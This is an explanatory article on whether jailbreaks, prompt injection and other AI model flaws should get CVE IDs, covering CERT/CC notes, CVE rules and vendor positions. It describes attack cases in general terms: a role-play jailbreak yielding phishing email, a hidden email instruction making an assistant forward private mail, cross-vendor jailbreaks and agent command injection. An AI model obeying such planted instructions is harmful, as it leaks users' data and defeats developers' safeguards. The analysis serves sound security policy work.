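# Do AI Model Flaws Count as Security Vulnerabilities? CERT/CC's Position and the Debate

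## What does "vulnerability" mean, and why do AI models strain the term?

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that lets someone get around the rules meant to protect it. Over more than three decades, companies, researchers and governments have built a process for handling these weaknesses. Whoever finds one reports it privately, the maker repairs the product, and a public notice with a standard number goes out so that users know what to install. AI models go wrong in ways that resemble vulnerabilities. A user can word a request so that a chatbot produces something its developer meant it to refuse (a jailbreak). A stranger can plant instructions in a web page or an email that an AI assistant then follows against its user's interests (prompt injection). A model can also produce false or harmful output when nobody has attacked it. Security bodies, AI developers and researchers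 disagree over which of these problems the software process should handle, and part of the disagreement is about what "vulnerability" covers.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports between people who find vulnerabilities and software makers since 1988. It has its own definition of a vulnerability, and the main international scheme for numbering vulnerabilities now includes the same wording in its definition.

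### How a bug gets a number

The routine is formally called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC describes the roles in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). A finder discovers the problem, and a reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report and writes a fix, which deployers, from hospital IT departments to home users, install. A coordinator such as CERT/CC joins when the reporter and vendor can't resolve the matter directly. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* gives typical reasons, such as an unreachable vendor or a disagreement between vendor and reporter about whether the fault exists.

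The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each vulnerability a public identifier, the CVE ID. The non-profit MITRE runs the program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The program delegates the assignment of IDs to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include vendors, research groups and national response teams. CERT/CC is a CNA that also publishes its own vulnerability notes, under numbers that begin VU#. These notes do not match CVE IDs one to one. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Software Engineering Institute staff, points out that a note can cover several CVE IDs, or a problem outside the CVE Program's scope.

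CVE-2024-7344, for example, is a bug in Reloader, a program from the Taiwanese firm Howyar Technologies. Reloader runs while a PC is starting up, before Windows loads, when a protection called Secure Boot should admit only programs with a trusted digital signature. Reloader used custom loading code instead of the standard functions, as Wiz's *CVE-2024-7344* explains, and would run any start-up program stored in a specially crafted file, signed or not. In CERT/CC's note on the case, Vijay Sarvepalli writes that Martin Smolar of the security company ESET reported the bug to Howyar and the other affected vendors, and that Howyar worked with Smolar and CERT/CC to resolve it.

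CERT/CC reserved the ID CVE-2024-7344 on 31 July 2024, according to the copy of the record in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2024-7344* (2025), which lists seven affected products from seven companies. Howyar's fixed version has a September date in its version number. Two of the other products have fixed versions from late November, according to *CVE-2024-7344* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The CVE record went public on 14 January 2025, and the security firm Rapid7 added the bug to its database the same day. Its entry, *Microsoft Windows* (2025), lists the Windows updates to install.

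CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days from report to publication, whether or not a patch exists, with room to negotiate. In this case, at least five and a half months passed. Under the same policy, vendors that are CNAs get the first chance to assign IDs to their own bugs. CERT/CC assigns the ID when no affected vendor is a CNA, when the vendor declines or is unable to, or when it is unclear who should in a case with many vendors. Many cases need no coordinator. In June 2024, ESET reported a flaw in Telegram's Android app, and Telegram replied about two weeks later that it had fixed it. ESET, itself a CNA, published the record on 23 July, according to the timeline in GCVE's *CVE-2024-7014* (2024).

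People dispute which flaws should get a CVE ID because much of the work of finding and fixing flaws depends on these IDs. Spring and colleagues describe a typical scanner, which detects that a server runs, say, version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server and returns the CVE IDs for that version. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts no entry without a CVE ID. When US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. Spring and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the work is "not driven by vulnerabilities so much as it is driven by CVE-IDs". A serious, publicly known flaw without an ID may therefore never appear on an administrator's list of things to fix.

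Giving an AI flaw a CVE ID would bring it into the CVE system but would not settle how much it matters. According to the CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the programme exists to solve a naming problem, and Ray Carney of the scanner company Tenable added that an organisation cannot tell from a CVE record what to fix first.

### Two definitions that partly overlap

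CERT/CC's reference page *Vulnerability* defines the term as a "set of conditions or behaviors" that makes possible the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A policy here is a rule about what may happen in a system. It can be explicit, such as a manual's statement that only administrators can read a certain log, or implicit, such as the unwritten rule that strangers may not read a user's email. Design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems can create a vulnerability even when the code contains no mistake.

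The same page also gives a looser working description of a vulnerability as an undesirable, exploitable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things "that wouldn't otherwise be available to them". Only this second description mentions an attacker, a difference that hardly matters for ordinary software but does matter for AI.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that somebody can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". These are the three classic goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that only the right people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The definition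 therefore requires a particular kind of damage, while CERT/CC's requires a broken rule.

The contrast is blurred because the CVE Program's sentence continues, after a semicolon, with CERT/CC's formula word for word. It is unclear from the rules how the two halves fit together, so a reader can take the second as a restatement of the first or as an alternative to it. A later rule supports reading it as an alternative. Under that rule, conditions without a "security impact" should not count as vulnerabilities, and the examples of such an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, "or another violation of security policy".

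The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) already contained the double wording, but some sources still use the narrower version. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes a CVE definition that contains only the damage test. So does the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software written in Erlang and related languages, in its guidance on what qualifies for an ID. People who cite "the CVE definition" in arguments about AI may therefore be referring to different wordings.

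Neither wording is a strict test. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) disclaimed any strict definition and mostly left CNAs to decide for themselves. If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, everyone else had to accept that. The CVE Program has since added a good deal of guidance, and the owner's view is no longer binding, though other CNAs "should" agree with it. CNAs must still use judgement, including on whether something violates a security policy. A CNA that cannot decide after an honest effort should assign a CVE ID.

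The CVE Program also forbids CNAs to base a decision about assigning an ID solely on the type of technology, including AI. Art Manion and Kent Landfield presented this rule at a workshop (CVE Program, 2024). A CNA therefore cannot reject a report merely because the product is an AI model, though it can still find that the report describes no vulnerability.

### Model, application and service

Reloader was a file on people's computers, with a version number and a later version that fixed it, but "an AI" is usually several things. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text or images. The application is the ordinary code around the model that assembles its input, fetches documents, and may give it access to tools such as a mailbox. The hosted service is the application running on the developer's machines, which customers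 reach over the internet.

Bugs in an AI system's ordinary code fit the existing meaning of "vulnerability". Spring and colleagues note that a memory error in TensorFlow, a library for building models, gets a CVE ID like any other. Prompt injection in an application can get one too. A CVE record republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, describes prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for managing code, and lists fixed versions (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2) as a record for a conventional bug would. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* would limit CVE IDs to flaws like these.

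Flaws in a model's weights are harder to fit to the term because there is no faulty line of code to point to, and the repair may mean retraining the model or narrowing its purpose. Cattell and colleagues add that models lack distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states. A bug like Reloader's either lets the unsigned program run or does not, while a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Users also expect models to make some errors. A vendor learns little from one email that slips past a spam filter, but a simple recipe for getting any email past it is worth reporting.

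Hosting also makes the term harder to apply. Cattell and colleagues observe that most consumer models run as closed services whose users cannot see versions, and that nobody outside the developer can reproduce a problem once the model has changed. Customers have nothing to patch. In the terms of CERT/CC's guide, the vendor is also the deployer and can fix the service directly, and public disclosure is less common in such cases. This weakens the practical argument for a CVE ID, but an ID is still possible, since the CVE Program has a special tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services.

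### Three reports, two definitions

Suppose the developer of an AI assistant receives three reports. In the first, a user got the model to write a convincing phishing email through role-play, although the developer's published rules forbid such emails. In the second, someone sent a customer a message containing a hidden instruction, and when the assistant read the inbox, it forwarded the customer's private mail to the sender. The third is from a customer who asked an honest question about a medicine and was told a dangerously wrong dose.

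| Report | Harms confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Violates a security policy, if that means rules on access? | Violates a security policy, if that includes content rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak yields a phishing email | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden instruction leaks mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False medical advice, no attacker | No | No | Arguably, unless the definition needs an attacker |

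Both definitions cover the leaked mail, because a stranger has read private messages, which is a loss of confidentiality, and the assistant has broken a rule too obvious to write down. It is less clear whether the flaw lies in the model or the application. The model followed an instruction it should have treated as text, but the application let it read untrusted messages and send mail with the same permissions. The classification of the cause is also unsettled. The catalogue entry for prompt injection that CIRCL republishes includes a caution that an instruction from an untrusted third party may belong under a different weakness.

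Whether the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition. It fails the damage test because nobody has read or altered data without permission and the service still works. Any victim would be a person outside the system who later opens the email. The jailbreak would pass if "integrity" were stretched to mean that the model behaves as its developer intended, but then nearly any misbehaviour would pass too. Had the same role-play extracted another customer's records, it would have passed as a breach of confidentiality, because this test depends on the result rather than the method. Under CERT/CC's wording, the answer depends on whether "do not write phishing emails" is a security policy. If it is, the jailbreak qualifies, because the rule is explicit and a set of conditions exists under which a user can break it.

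It is unclear whether a developer's content policy counts as a "security policy". The CVE Program capitalises the terms its glossary defines, and its rules put "security policy" in lower case, so the term has no official definition. MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses gives some support to both sides. Its definition of authorisation ties "implicit and explicit security policies" to who may have access to a resource, which supports the narrow reading that content rules are not security policy. But the catalogue also describes a weakness in which a product fails to check that a generative model's output fits "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". That phrase distinguishes content policy from security policy, yet failures of both appear in the same security catalogue. The narrow reading seems more natural, but a developer who publishes content rules, trains the model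 to follow them and bans users who get around them is clearly treating them as more than style guidelines.

Under the CVE Program's current rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation technique also should not normally count as a vulnerability. If a model's trained refusals are that kind of safeguard, most jailbreaks would not count. The rule has exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" or has a specific flaw in its implementation. The 2024 edition gave a different example of an exception, a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". That example, since removed, would have helped a finder argue that a jailbreak counted if the model had been advertised as refusing phishing requests.

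If content rules count as security policy, so that the jailbreak qualifies as a vulnerability, the wrong dose becomes hard to exclude. It does not seem to fit either definition, since no one exploited anything and a false answer is a failure of quality or safety, which is why some researchers prefer a wider term such as "flaw". But the developer presumably also has a rule against dangerous medical advice, the model has broken it, and CERT/CC's formal definition does not mention an attacker. Excluding the wrong dose requires either CERT/CC's looser description, which involves an exploitable feature and an attacker, or an independent reason why one content rule concerns security and the other does not. Phishing is at least a security matter in the everyday sense, but a request for instructions to make a poison would be harder to classify.

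Under the CVE Program's rules, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity to assign an ID, and that CNA is often the product's own supplier. An AI developer that is a CNA for its own products will therefore usually be the first to decide whether its content rules are a security policy. If the jailbreak is already public and the supplier declines to assign an ID, a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must make its own determination. If the jailbreak is still private and the supplier finds no vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute.

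## What has CERT/CC said and done about flaws in AI models?

CERT/CC can publish a vulnerability note about a flaw that has no CVE ID, so it does not have to wait for an AI developer to decide that its model has a vulnerability. It has used this freedom for AI flaws since 2020, first for a weakness in the usual way of training neural networks and later for jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. Its staff have also written about whether such flaws should get CVE IDs, but a staff paper is weaker evidence of CERT/CC's position than a note published under its own name.

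### A vulnerability in an algorithm

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published its note VU#425163 on gradient descent, a training method in which a program measures how wrong a network's answers are, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The note concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs by the person shown. Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright, who wrote the note, warn that an attacker who can influence the input can make a classifier trained this way give a label the attacker chooses. They call this "a vulnerability in the algorithm", meaning that it affects every classifier trained with gradient descent, not just one company's product.

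The note includes a formal version. If the classifier gives an input *x* the label *y*, the attacker looks for an input *x′* that differs from *x* by less than some small amount ε but gets a different label. The note lets ε be arbitrary, which is too strong if taken literally, since a small enough change will normally leave the label as it was. But attacks of this general kind do work. Researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made spectacle frames, and had made a Tesla on a closed course change lanes by putting stickers on the road. In the cases known to CERT/CC, finding a suitable input took between seconds and weeks on ordinary hardware.

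In the Reloader case, users could install a fixed version. For the gradient descent flaw, CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training models on examples of attacks, which makes them harder to fool but does not guarantee protection. It also recommended surrounding the models with ordinary security measures. It notified no vendors, because the advice was generic, and it listed no CVE ID.

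### What if machine-learning flaws had CVE IDs?

Later that year, three of the note's four writers and April Galyardt, also of the Software Engineering Institute, wrote a paper on what would follow if flaws like this one got IDs. Spring and colleagues present the paper as a thought experiment, and it does not commit CERT/CC to anything. They consider one case in which the ID belongs to an algorithm, such as gradient descent, and another in which it belongs to a "model object", meaning one trained set of weights.

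Spring and colleagues use two publicly available programs for detecting people in images as their example of a flawed model object. They nickname the flaw's imaginary CVE ID "CVE-tee" because other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from detectors of this type. A model object is more like an ordinary product than an algorithm is, because it has a version and can stay in use for years. CVE-2019-8760 may be a precedent. It describes a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but Apple released no details.

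Spring and colleagues examined both cases under each of the six services that security teams divide vulnerability management into: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Discovery would change least. Academics had published more than 1,900 papers on fooling models since 2014, and they would start to count as vulnerability finders. The number of findings would be a bigger problem. Every trained model at the time could be beaten by an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning system would be released with an open CVE ID. Spring and colleagues thought this might be a useful warning. They also predicted at most several hundred new IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with every machine-learning system having one.

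At report intake, staff decide how urgent a report is, often with the help of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. Spring and colleagues tried it on the gradient descent flaw. An attacker may be able to work over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without a password or any action by a user. A fooled model can also make the car around it crash. The score came out at 10.0, the maximum. They suspected that the fault lay with CVSS, which asks for a "reasonable worst case" and gives little help with an algorithm that could be used almost anywhere. (In the note itself the CVSS fields are blank, and the displayed score is 0.)

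A lack of records makes both analysis and coordination harder. A security team has to know whether it runs the vulnerable component, and a coordinator has to know whom to warn, but vendors rarely reveal which algorithms or models their products contain. Some might consider that information a trade secret. Spring and colleagues also expected a new CVE ID to puzzle academics who had discussed the problem for years. If researchers saw a CVE ID as a black mark, they might stop sharing their models.

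Machine-learning researchers usually publish attacks without warning anyone first. Spring and colleagues call a conflict between this custom and coordinated disclosure "almost certain" but do not predict which side would change its practice.

The last service, response, depends on finding the affected systems and being able to do something about them. Scanners that look up version numbers would probably miss a vulnerable algorithm, so no one might ever match its ID to a running system. If owners did find a match, there might be no fix, and they would have to add other protections, accept the risk or stop using the system. An ID for a model object helps here because the advice can be specific. For example, an owner could counter the T-shirt by switching to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

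### The rules allowed it, but the analysts had doubts

Spring and colleagues then checked the gradient descent flaw against the CVE Program's rules of the time. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could declare the flaw a vulnerability. The flaw could still violate a security policy if the acceptable error rate counts as one, because an attacker who can produce rare errors at will breaks that policy. It also seemed likely to cause harm in at least some products.

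For flaws in shared designs, the number of IDs depended on whether developers could use the design securely. If they could, each faulty product needed its own ID. If there was no secure way to use it, one ID covered everything. Computer arithmetic with decimals falls under the first case, because its errors are well known and programmers can avoid them. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so one ID was appropriate. Spring and colleagues conclude that the flaw "deserves a CVE ID" under the rules as written, and that the written guidance would not have to change. Their finding applies to the 2020 rules, which the CVE Program has since replaced.

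In discussions with CERT/CC's analysts, several people, including some of the paper's writers, still preferred to treat the flaw as a category of weakness, listed in a catalogue of mistakes to avoid alongside entries such as "buffer overflow". Individual products would not inherit an ID from it. One worry was that the flaw has no owner. Another was that many models never receive input from an attacker, so a product's use of gradient descent does not show that anyone can exploit it. The analysts also pointed out that many organisations require staff to fix every flaw with a CVE ID promptly, which is awkward when there is no fix. The paper makes no recommendation and leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

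These objections are strongest against assigning an ID to an algorithm. Two of them are much weaker for a company's chatbot, because it has an owner and constantly takes input from strangers. The lack of a dependable fix is the only strong objection left in that case.

Spring and colleagues also limit what counts as security. They acknowledge that machine-learning systems often embed bias and inequity, but they place fairness, equity and stability outside their subject because people do not usually regard a system's fidelity to "a particular substantive policy choice" as a security question. This clearly excludes a recruitment model that marks down women when nobody has tampered with it. The implications for jailbreaks, which the paper does not discuss, are less clear. A ban on writing phishing emails is also a substantive policy choice, but a jailbreak involves someone deliberately defeating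 that ban.

### From a thought experiment to a response team

By 2023, Spring was a senior technical adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors both the CVE Program and CERT/CC's notes. He took a firmer line there, writing with Lai in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software and that AI engineers "must institute vulnerability identifiers" such as CVE IDs. The post gives no test for which flaws should receive one. The recommendation to use identifiers directly follows advice on stopping model files from running untrusted code, which is a conventional software problem. Lai and Spring separately discuss inputs that fool a model, which they treat as an AI-specific issue that matters mainly once the rest of the system is secure. People can fairly cite the post in favour of CVE IDs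 for AI products, but Lai and Spring do not say that every model failure should have one, and the post represents CISA's position, not CERT/CC's.

CERT/CC's parent institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team analyses and responds to attacks on AI systems and researches ways to prevent them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* directs people who find AI vulnerabilities to the same form that CERT/CC uses for all software.

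Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, explained at the 2024 RSA security conference what the team means by "vulnerabilities". According to Infosecurity Magazine, she included traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning (the deliberate fooling or corruption of models), and flaws that lead to "joint cyber-AI attacks". The description of *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT*, a Software Engineering Institute podcast with McIlvenny, gives almost the same list, but as threats to defend against. Every item on both lists involves or implies an adversary. A jailbreak could fit under adversarial machine learning, but a wrong answer to an honest medical question doesn't clearly fit any of the categories.

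McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill also presented lessons from the team's first six months. The first was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", which is a reason to handle AI reports through existing security channels but does not help decide which AI failures are vulnerabilities. Other, more practical lessons were that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system and not only in the model, that the systems' complexity makes diagnosis harder, and that the tools for finding flaws "aren't there yet". McIlvenny estimated that at least a fifth of the team's structure would have to change.

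In March 2024, Householder, posting as ahouseholder (2024) in the GitHub thread *CVD for AI/ML*, proposed adding AI to CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure and basing the new material on the 2020 thought experiment. He later added that staff had written a white paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, and that moving its content into the guide would probably settle the matter. The 2020 paper had thus become a starting point for CERT/CC's official guidance, although it had reached no verdict on CVE IDs.

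### Two jailbreaks across many services

CERT/CC then began to publish notes on chatbots. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notes from mid-January to early July 2025, and four concern AI. Two cover flaws in the code of the data-analysis tool PandasAI and of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. The other two cover ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards. In the title of one, from 30 January, CERT/CC states that ChatGPT-4o "contains security bypass vulnerability".

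The other, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), is the clearest evidence of how CERT/CC treats jailbreaks. Christopher Cullen wrote it, and CERT/CC published it on 25 April 2025. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. CERT/CC lists eight services affected by one jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The other jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI.

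CERT/CC rates the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own". They could give a user instructions on drugs, weapons, phishing or malware, and a criminal could use a legitimate service to conceal the activity. CERT/CC considered the risk greater because the same method worked almost everywhere, which it took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". That inference is reasonable, since eight services are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance, but CERT/CC does not identify a common cause here, though it could in the gradient descent note.

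The missing cause would have mattered if anyone had tried to assign IDs to the jailbreaks under the rules that Spring and colleagues examined. There was a case for one shared ID if no developer knew how to build a chatbot that resists the jailbreaks, but if some did, each vulnerable service would have needed its own.

CERT/CC handled the case much like an ordinary one involving many vendors. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published 50 days after the first notices, close to its default of 45 days, but only 17 days after notifying X. Microsoft is not on the list of vendors, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

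The note contains one vendor's reply, from DeepSeek, dated 27 March. The example sent to DeepSeek apparently seemed to expose the model's "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. DeepSeek answered that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. It considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's security protection.

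DeepSeek's point about leakage is a good one. If the secrets were invented, no confidential information leaked, and the strongest reason to call the reported flaw a conventional vulnerability is gone. The point about architecture is weaker, because a vulnerability need not be architectural. Most CVE IDs are for mistakes in particular products, and CERT/CC's definition requires only that someone can violate a security policy. DeepSeek itself described a jailbreak as a way of "bypassing security restrictions", which comes close to conceding that such a policy existed.

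CERT/CC lists the status of the other six vendors as unknown and records no statement from them. Elsewhere in the note, however, it writes that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some may have replied by other routes. DeepSeek's status is also confusing, since CERT/CC names DeepSeek's service as affected by both jailbreaks but marks the company "Not Affected" by one, presumably because of its reply.

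The note contains no CVE ID. CERT/CC also issued a machine-readable version, which lists both jailbreaks under "vulnerabilities" and identifies them only as VU#667211. That heading is part of the standard file format, so it proves little about CERT/CC's view. The only product status in the file is that DeepSeek's products are not affected by one of the jailbreaks. A company that relied on software to read such notices would therefore have found no affected products.

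CERT/CC does not explain why there is no CVE ID. It may have judged that jailbreaks fall outside the CVE Program, left the decision to the vendors, or seen little use in an ID for services that customers cannot patch. The note does show that CERT/CC will coordinate and publish a jailbreak as a security problem even when no customer data has leaked. CERT/CC describes the harm as a bypass of the services' "security and safety guidelines", which treats content rules much like a security policy without explicitly calling them one.

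### Flaws that did get CVE IDs

Some later AI cases did receive IDs, and they involved software around a model. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2 March 2026) concerns a framework for building AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. An attacker can make an agent run commands on the host computer by putting text in a chat prompt or in outside content that the agent reads. CERT/CC received no patch or statement from the vendor. The flaw has the ID CVE-2026-2256, according to VPN Central's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands*.

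Another CERT/CC note, VU#383552, covers an AI assistant called The Librarian. PointGuard AI's *The Librarian AI Vulnerability* links the note to CVE-2026-0612 and lists the impact as possible information leaks and misuse of the assistant's infrastructure. Security teams would already be familiar with the damage in both cases.

The gradient descent note, the April 2025 jailbreaks, MS-Agent and The Librarian are all consistent with a rule that CERT/CC publishes notes on model behaviour but IDs go only to flaws in the surrounding software. Four cases are too few to establish that rule, though, and they differ in other ways. MS-Agent is a specific product that people install on their own machines, so it would be easier to assign an ID to than a weakness shared by eight hosted services, whatever anyone thought about jailbreaks.

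### What CERT/CC now offers to do

McIlvenny described CERT/CC's role in AI most directly in July 2026, at the launch of FLARE-AI, a website for reporting AI flaws that can pass reports to CERT/CC. She said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that CERT/CC can issue both CVE IDs and vulnerability notes, so that affected vendors, companies that build on their models, and users all learn of a flaw. She argued that someone who finds a problem in one model usually tells one vendor and does not check whether others share it. CERT/CC can check, as it did with the two jailbreaks.

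McIlvenny described what CERT/CC can do, but she did not say which flaws would qualify for a CVE ID. Carnegie Mellon University says that specialists from CERT/CC and AISIRT review each report and arrange disclosure "if warranted", but it does not say what warrants disclosure. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability and its disclosure policy apply to AI as they do to other software, but neither settles whether a developer's content rules are a security policy. The fullest argument from its staff for giving a model flaw an ID is still the 2020 paper, which contains no recommendation. Someone who reports a new jailbreak can reasonably hope for a vulnerability note, especially if the jailbreak works on several companies' services, but cannot know in advance whether the jailbreak will get a CVE ID.

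## Why do critics say most model flaws should not get CVE IDs?

### The model is working as built

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and much of the software that runs on them, would almost never assign a CVE ID to a model. It says the real vulnerabilities are in applications and in frameworks, the libraries that load and run a model's weights. It sorts most proposals for model CVE IDs into three categories. The first is bugs in the software around a model, such as insecure session handling, and NVIDIA would assign any ID to that software. The second is supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights or poisoned training data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to checks on where files and data came from. The third is statistical behaviour common to machine learning, including bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to crafted inputs. NVIDIA does not consider this behaviour a vulnerability.

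NVIDIA treats a jailbreak as a crafted, hostile input that the application failed to detect or limit. The model itself applies its weights as trained. NVIDIA compares such attacks to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The database runs the commands correctly, and the fault lies with the website that passed them on.

The comparison with SQL injection is imperfect. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs the text. A language model receives its instructions and the user's text as one stream, and nobody has a reliable way to mark part of that stream as data only. The application's developer can filter requests and limit the damage but can't prevent the attack entirely, so some of the fault seems to lie with the model.

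NVIDIA also proposes two tests for assigning a CVE ID to a model, and thinks almost every proposed ID fails both. One is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The result depends on how that function is defined. If it is only to compute outputs from weights, a model can hardly ever fail, just as a processor doesn't fail when it runs a buggy program. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and if that is part of the function, a jailbreak is a failure.

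The other test is whether the problem is specific to one model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. This test is harder for supporters of CVE IDs to meet. The jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording, and users might learn little from an ID for each chatbot beyond the fact that chatbots can be jailbroken.

NVIDIA allows one exception. If someone poisons the training data so that a model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger, the resulting model is a specific file that people can track, and a CVE ID may be useful. The 2024 edition of the CVE Program's rules also lets CNAs treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has added a backdoor to it.

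The main reply to NVIDIA is that the outcome matters more than the mechanism. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes this view, under which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. NVIDIA could accept much of this, since it would also allow a CVE ID for such a leak but would name the application as the faulty product.

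The two views conflict when a model leaks data with no application around it. Suppose a hospital publishes the weights of a model that recites patients' records in response to certain prompts. NVIDIA suggests monitoring queries, but nobody can do that when anyone can download the model and run it privately. NVIDIA also suggests differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model, but developers usually apply it during training, where it changes the weights. Confidentiality has failed, and the only product that could be at fault is the model.

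The outcome view is less useful for a jailbreak that only produces a phishing email, because no data has leaked. But NVIDIA's argument that the fault lies in the application rather than the model doesn't rule out an ID here either, since one company usually runs both parts of a hosted chatbot. A finder could accept NVIDIA's reasoning and request an ID for the application, which failed to block the jailbreak. The dispute would then be about whether producing a phishing email is a security violation. NVIDIA assumes it is not, because it paraphrases the CVE definition as covering only confidentiality, integrity and availability, and omits the clause on security policies.

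### There is no patch and no fixed version

A CVE record normally identifies a safe version, but a flawed model may never have one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raised this problem in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, however, CNAs should assign IDs "whether or not a Fix is available". Users can respond in other ways, such as restricting what a model may do or no longer using it. Even OpenAI, which would not give a jailbreak an ID, is willing to disclose ordinary vulnerabilities once it has a solution or a "sufficient mitigation".

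Flaws that nobody could patch have also received CVE IDs. CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. MD5 became unsafe for many uses once attackers could make two different files with the same fingerprint, and the remedy was to stop using it. The 2024 rules cite this ID as an example of advances in computing turning an accepted technology into a vulnerability. They also cite CVE-2020-29380, which reflects changing attitudes to protocols that send data unencrypted. Under these rules, as in 2020, a shared specification that nobody can use securely gets a single ID.

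These cases show that a flaw can have an ID without a patch, but they are weaker evidence that an ID for a jailbreak would be useful. MD5 users could switch to stronger methods. Switching chatbots helps a company avoid a jailbreak only if the new chatbot resists it, and each of the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note worked on at least seven well-known services.

The lack of version numbers is a smaller obstacle. The 2024 rules let a CNA identify a product by dates as well as versions, so a record could list a chatbot as vulnerable until a certain date. Users would have to trust the developer about that date because they can't test the old model.

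Partial fixes also make it hard to count vulnerabilities. A developer may block one wording of a jailbreak, and someone may then find a paraphrase that works. Under the 2024 rules, a CNA may treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep using the old ID. If it can't tell whether two problems could be fixed separately, it should assign a single ID. A CNA could therefore avoid giving every paraphrase its own ID, but the single ID might stay open indefinitely.

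Companies seldom refuse reports about AI because there is no patch. Piao and colleagues found only two that gave this reason, including OpenAI, which said such problems cannot "be fixed directly". Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem was hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low.

### Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install

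OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, published a policy on CVE IDs on 20 November 2025. It generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. It will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues", which are flaws on the machines OpenAI runs. OpenAI gives no reason in the policy, but the usual one is that customers have nothing to patch.

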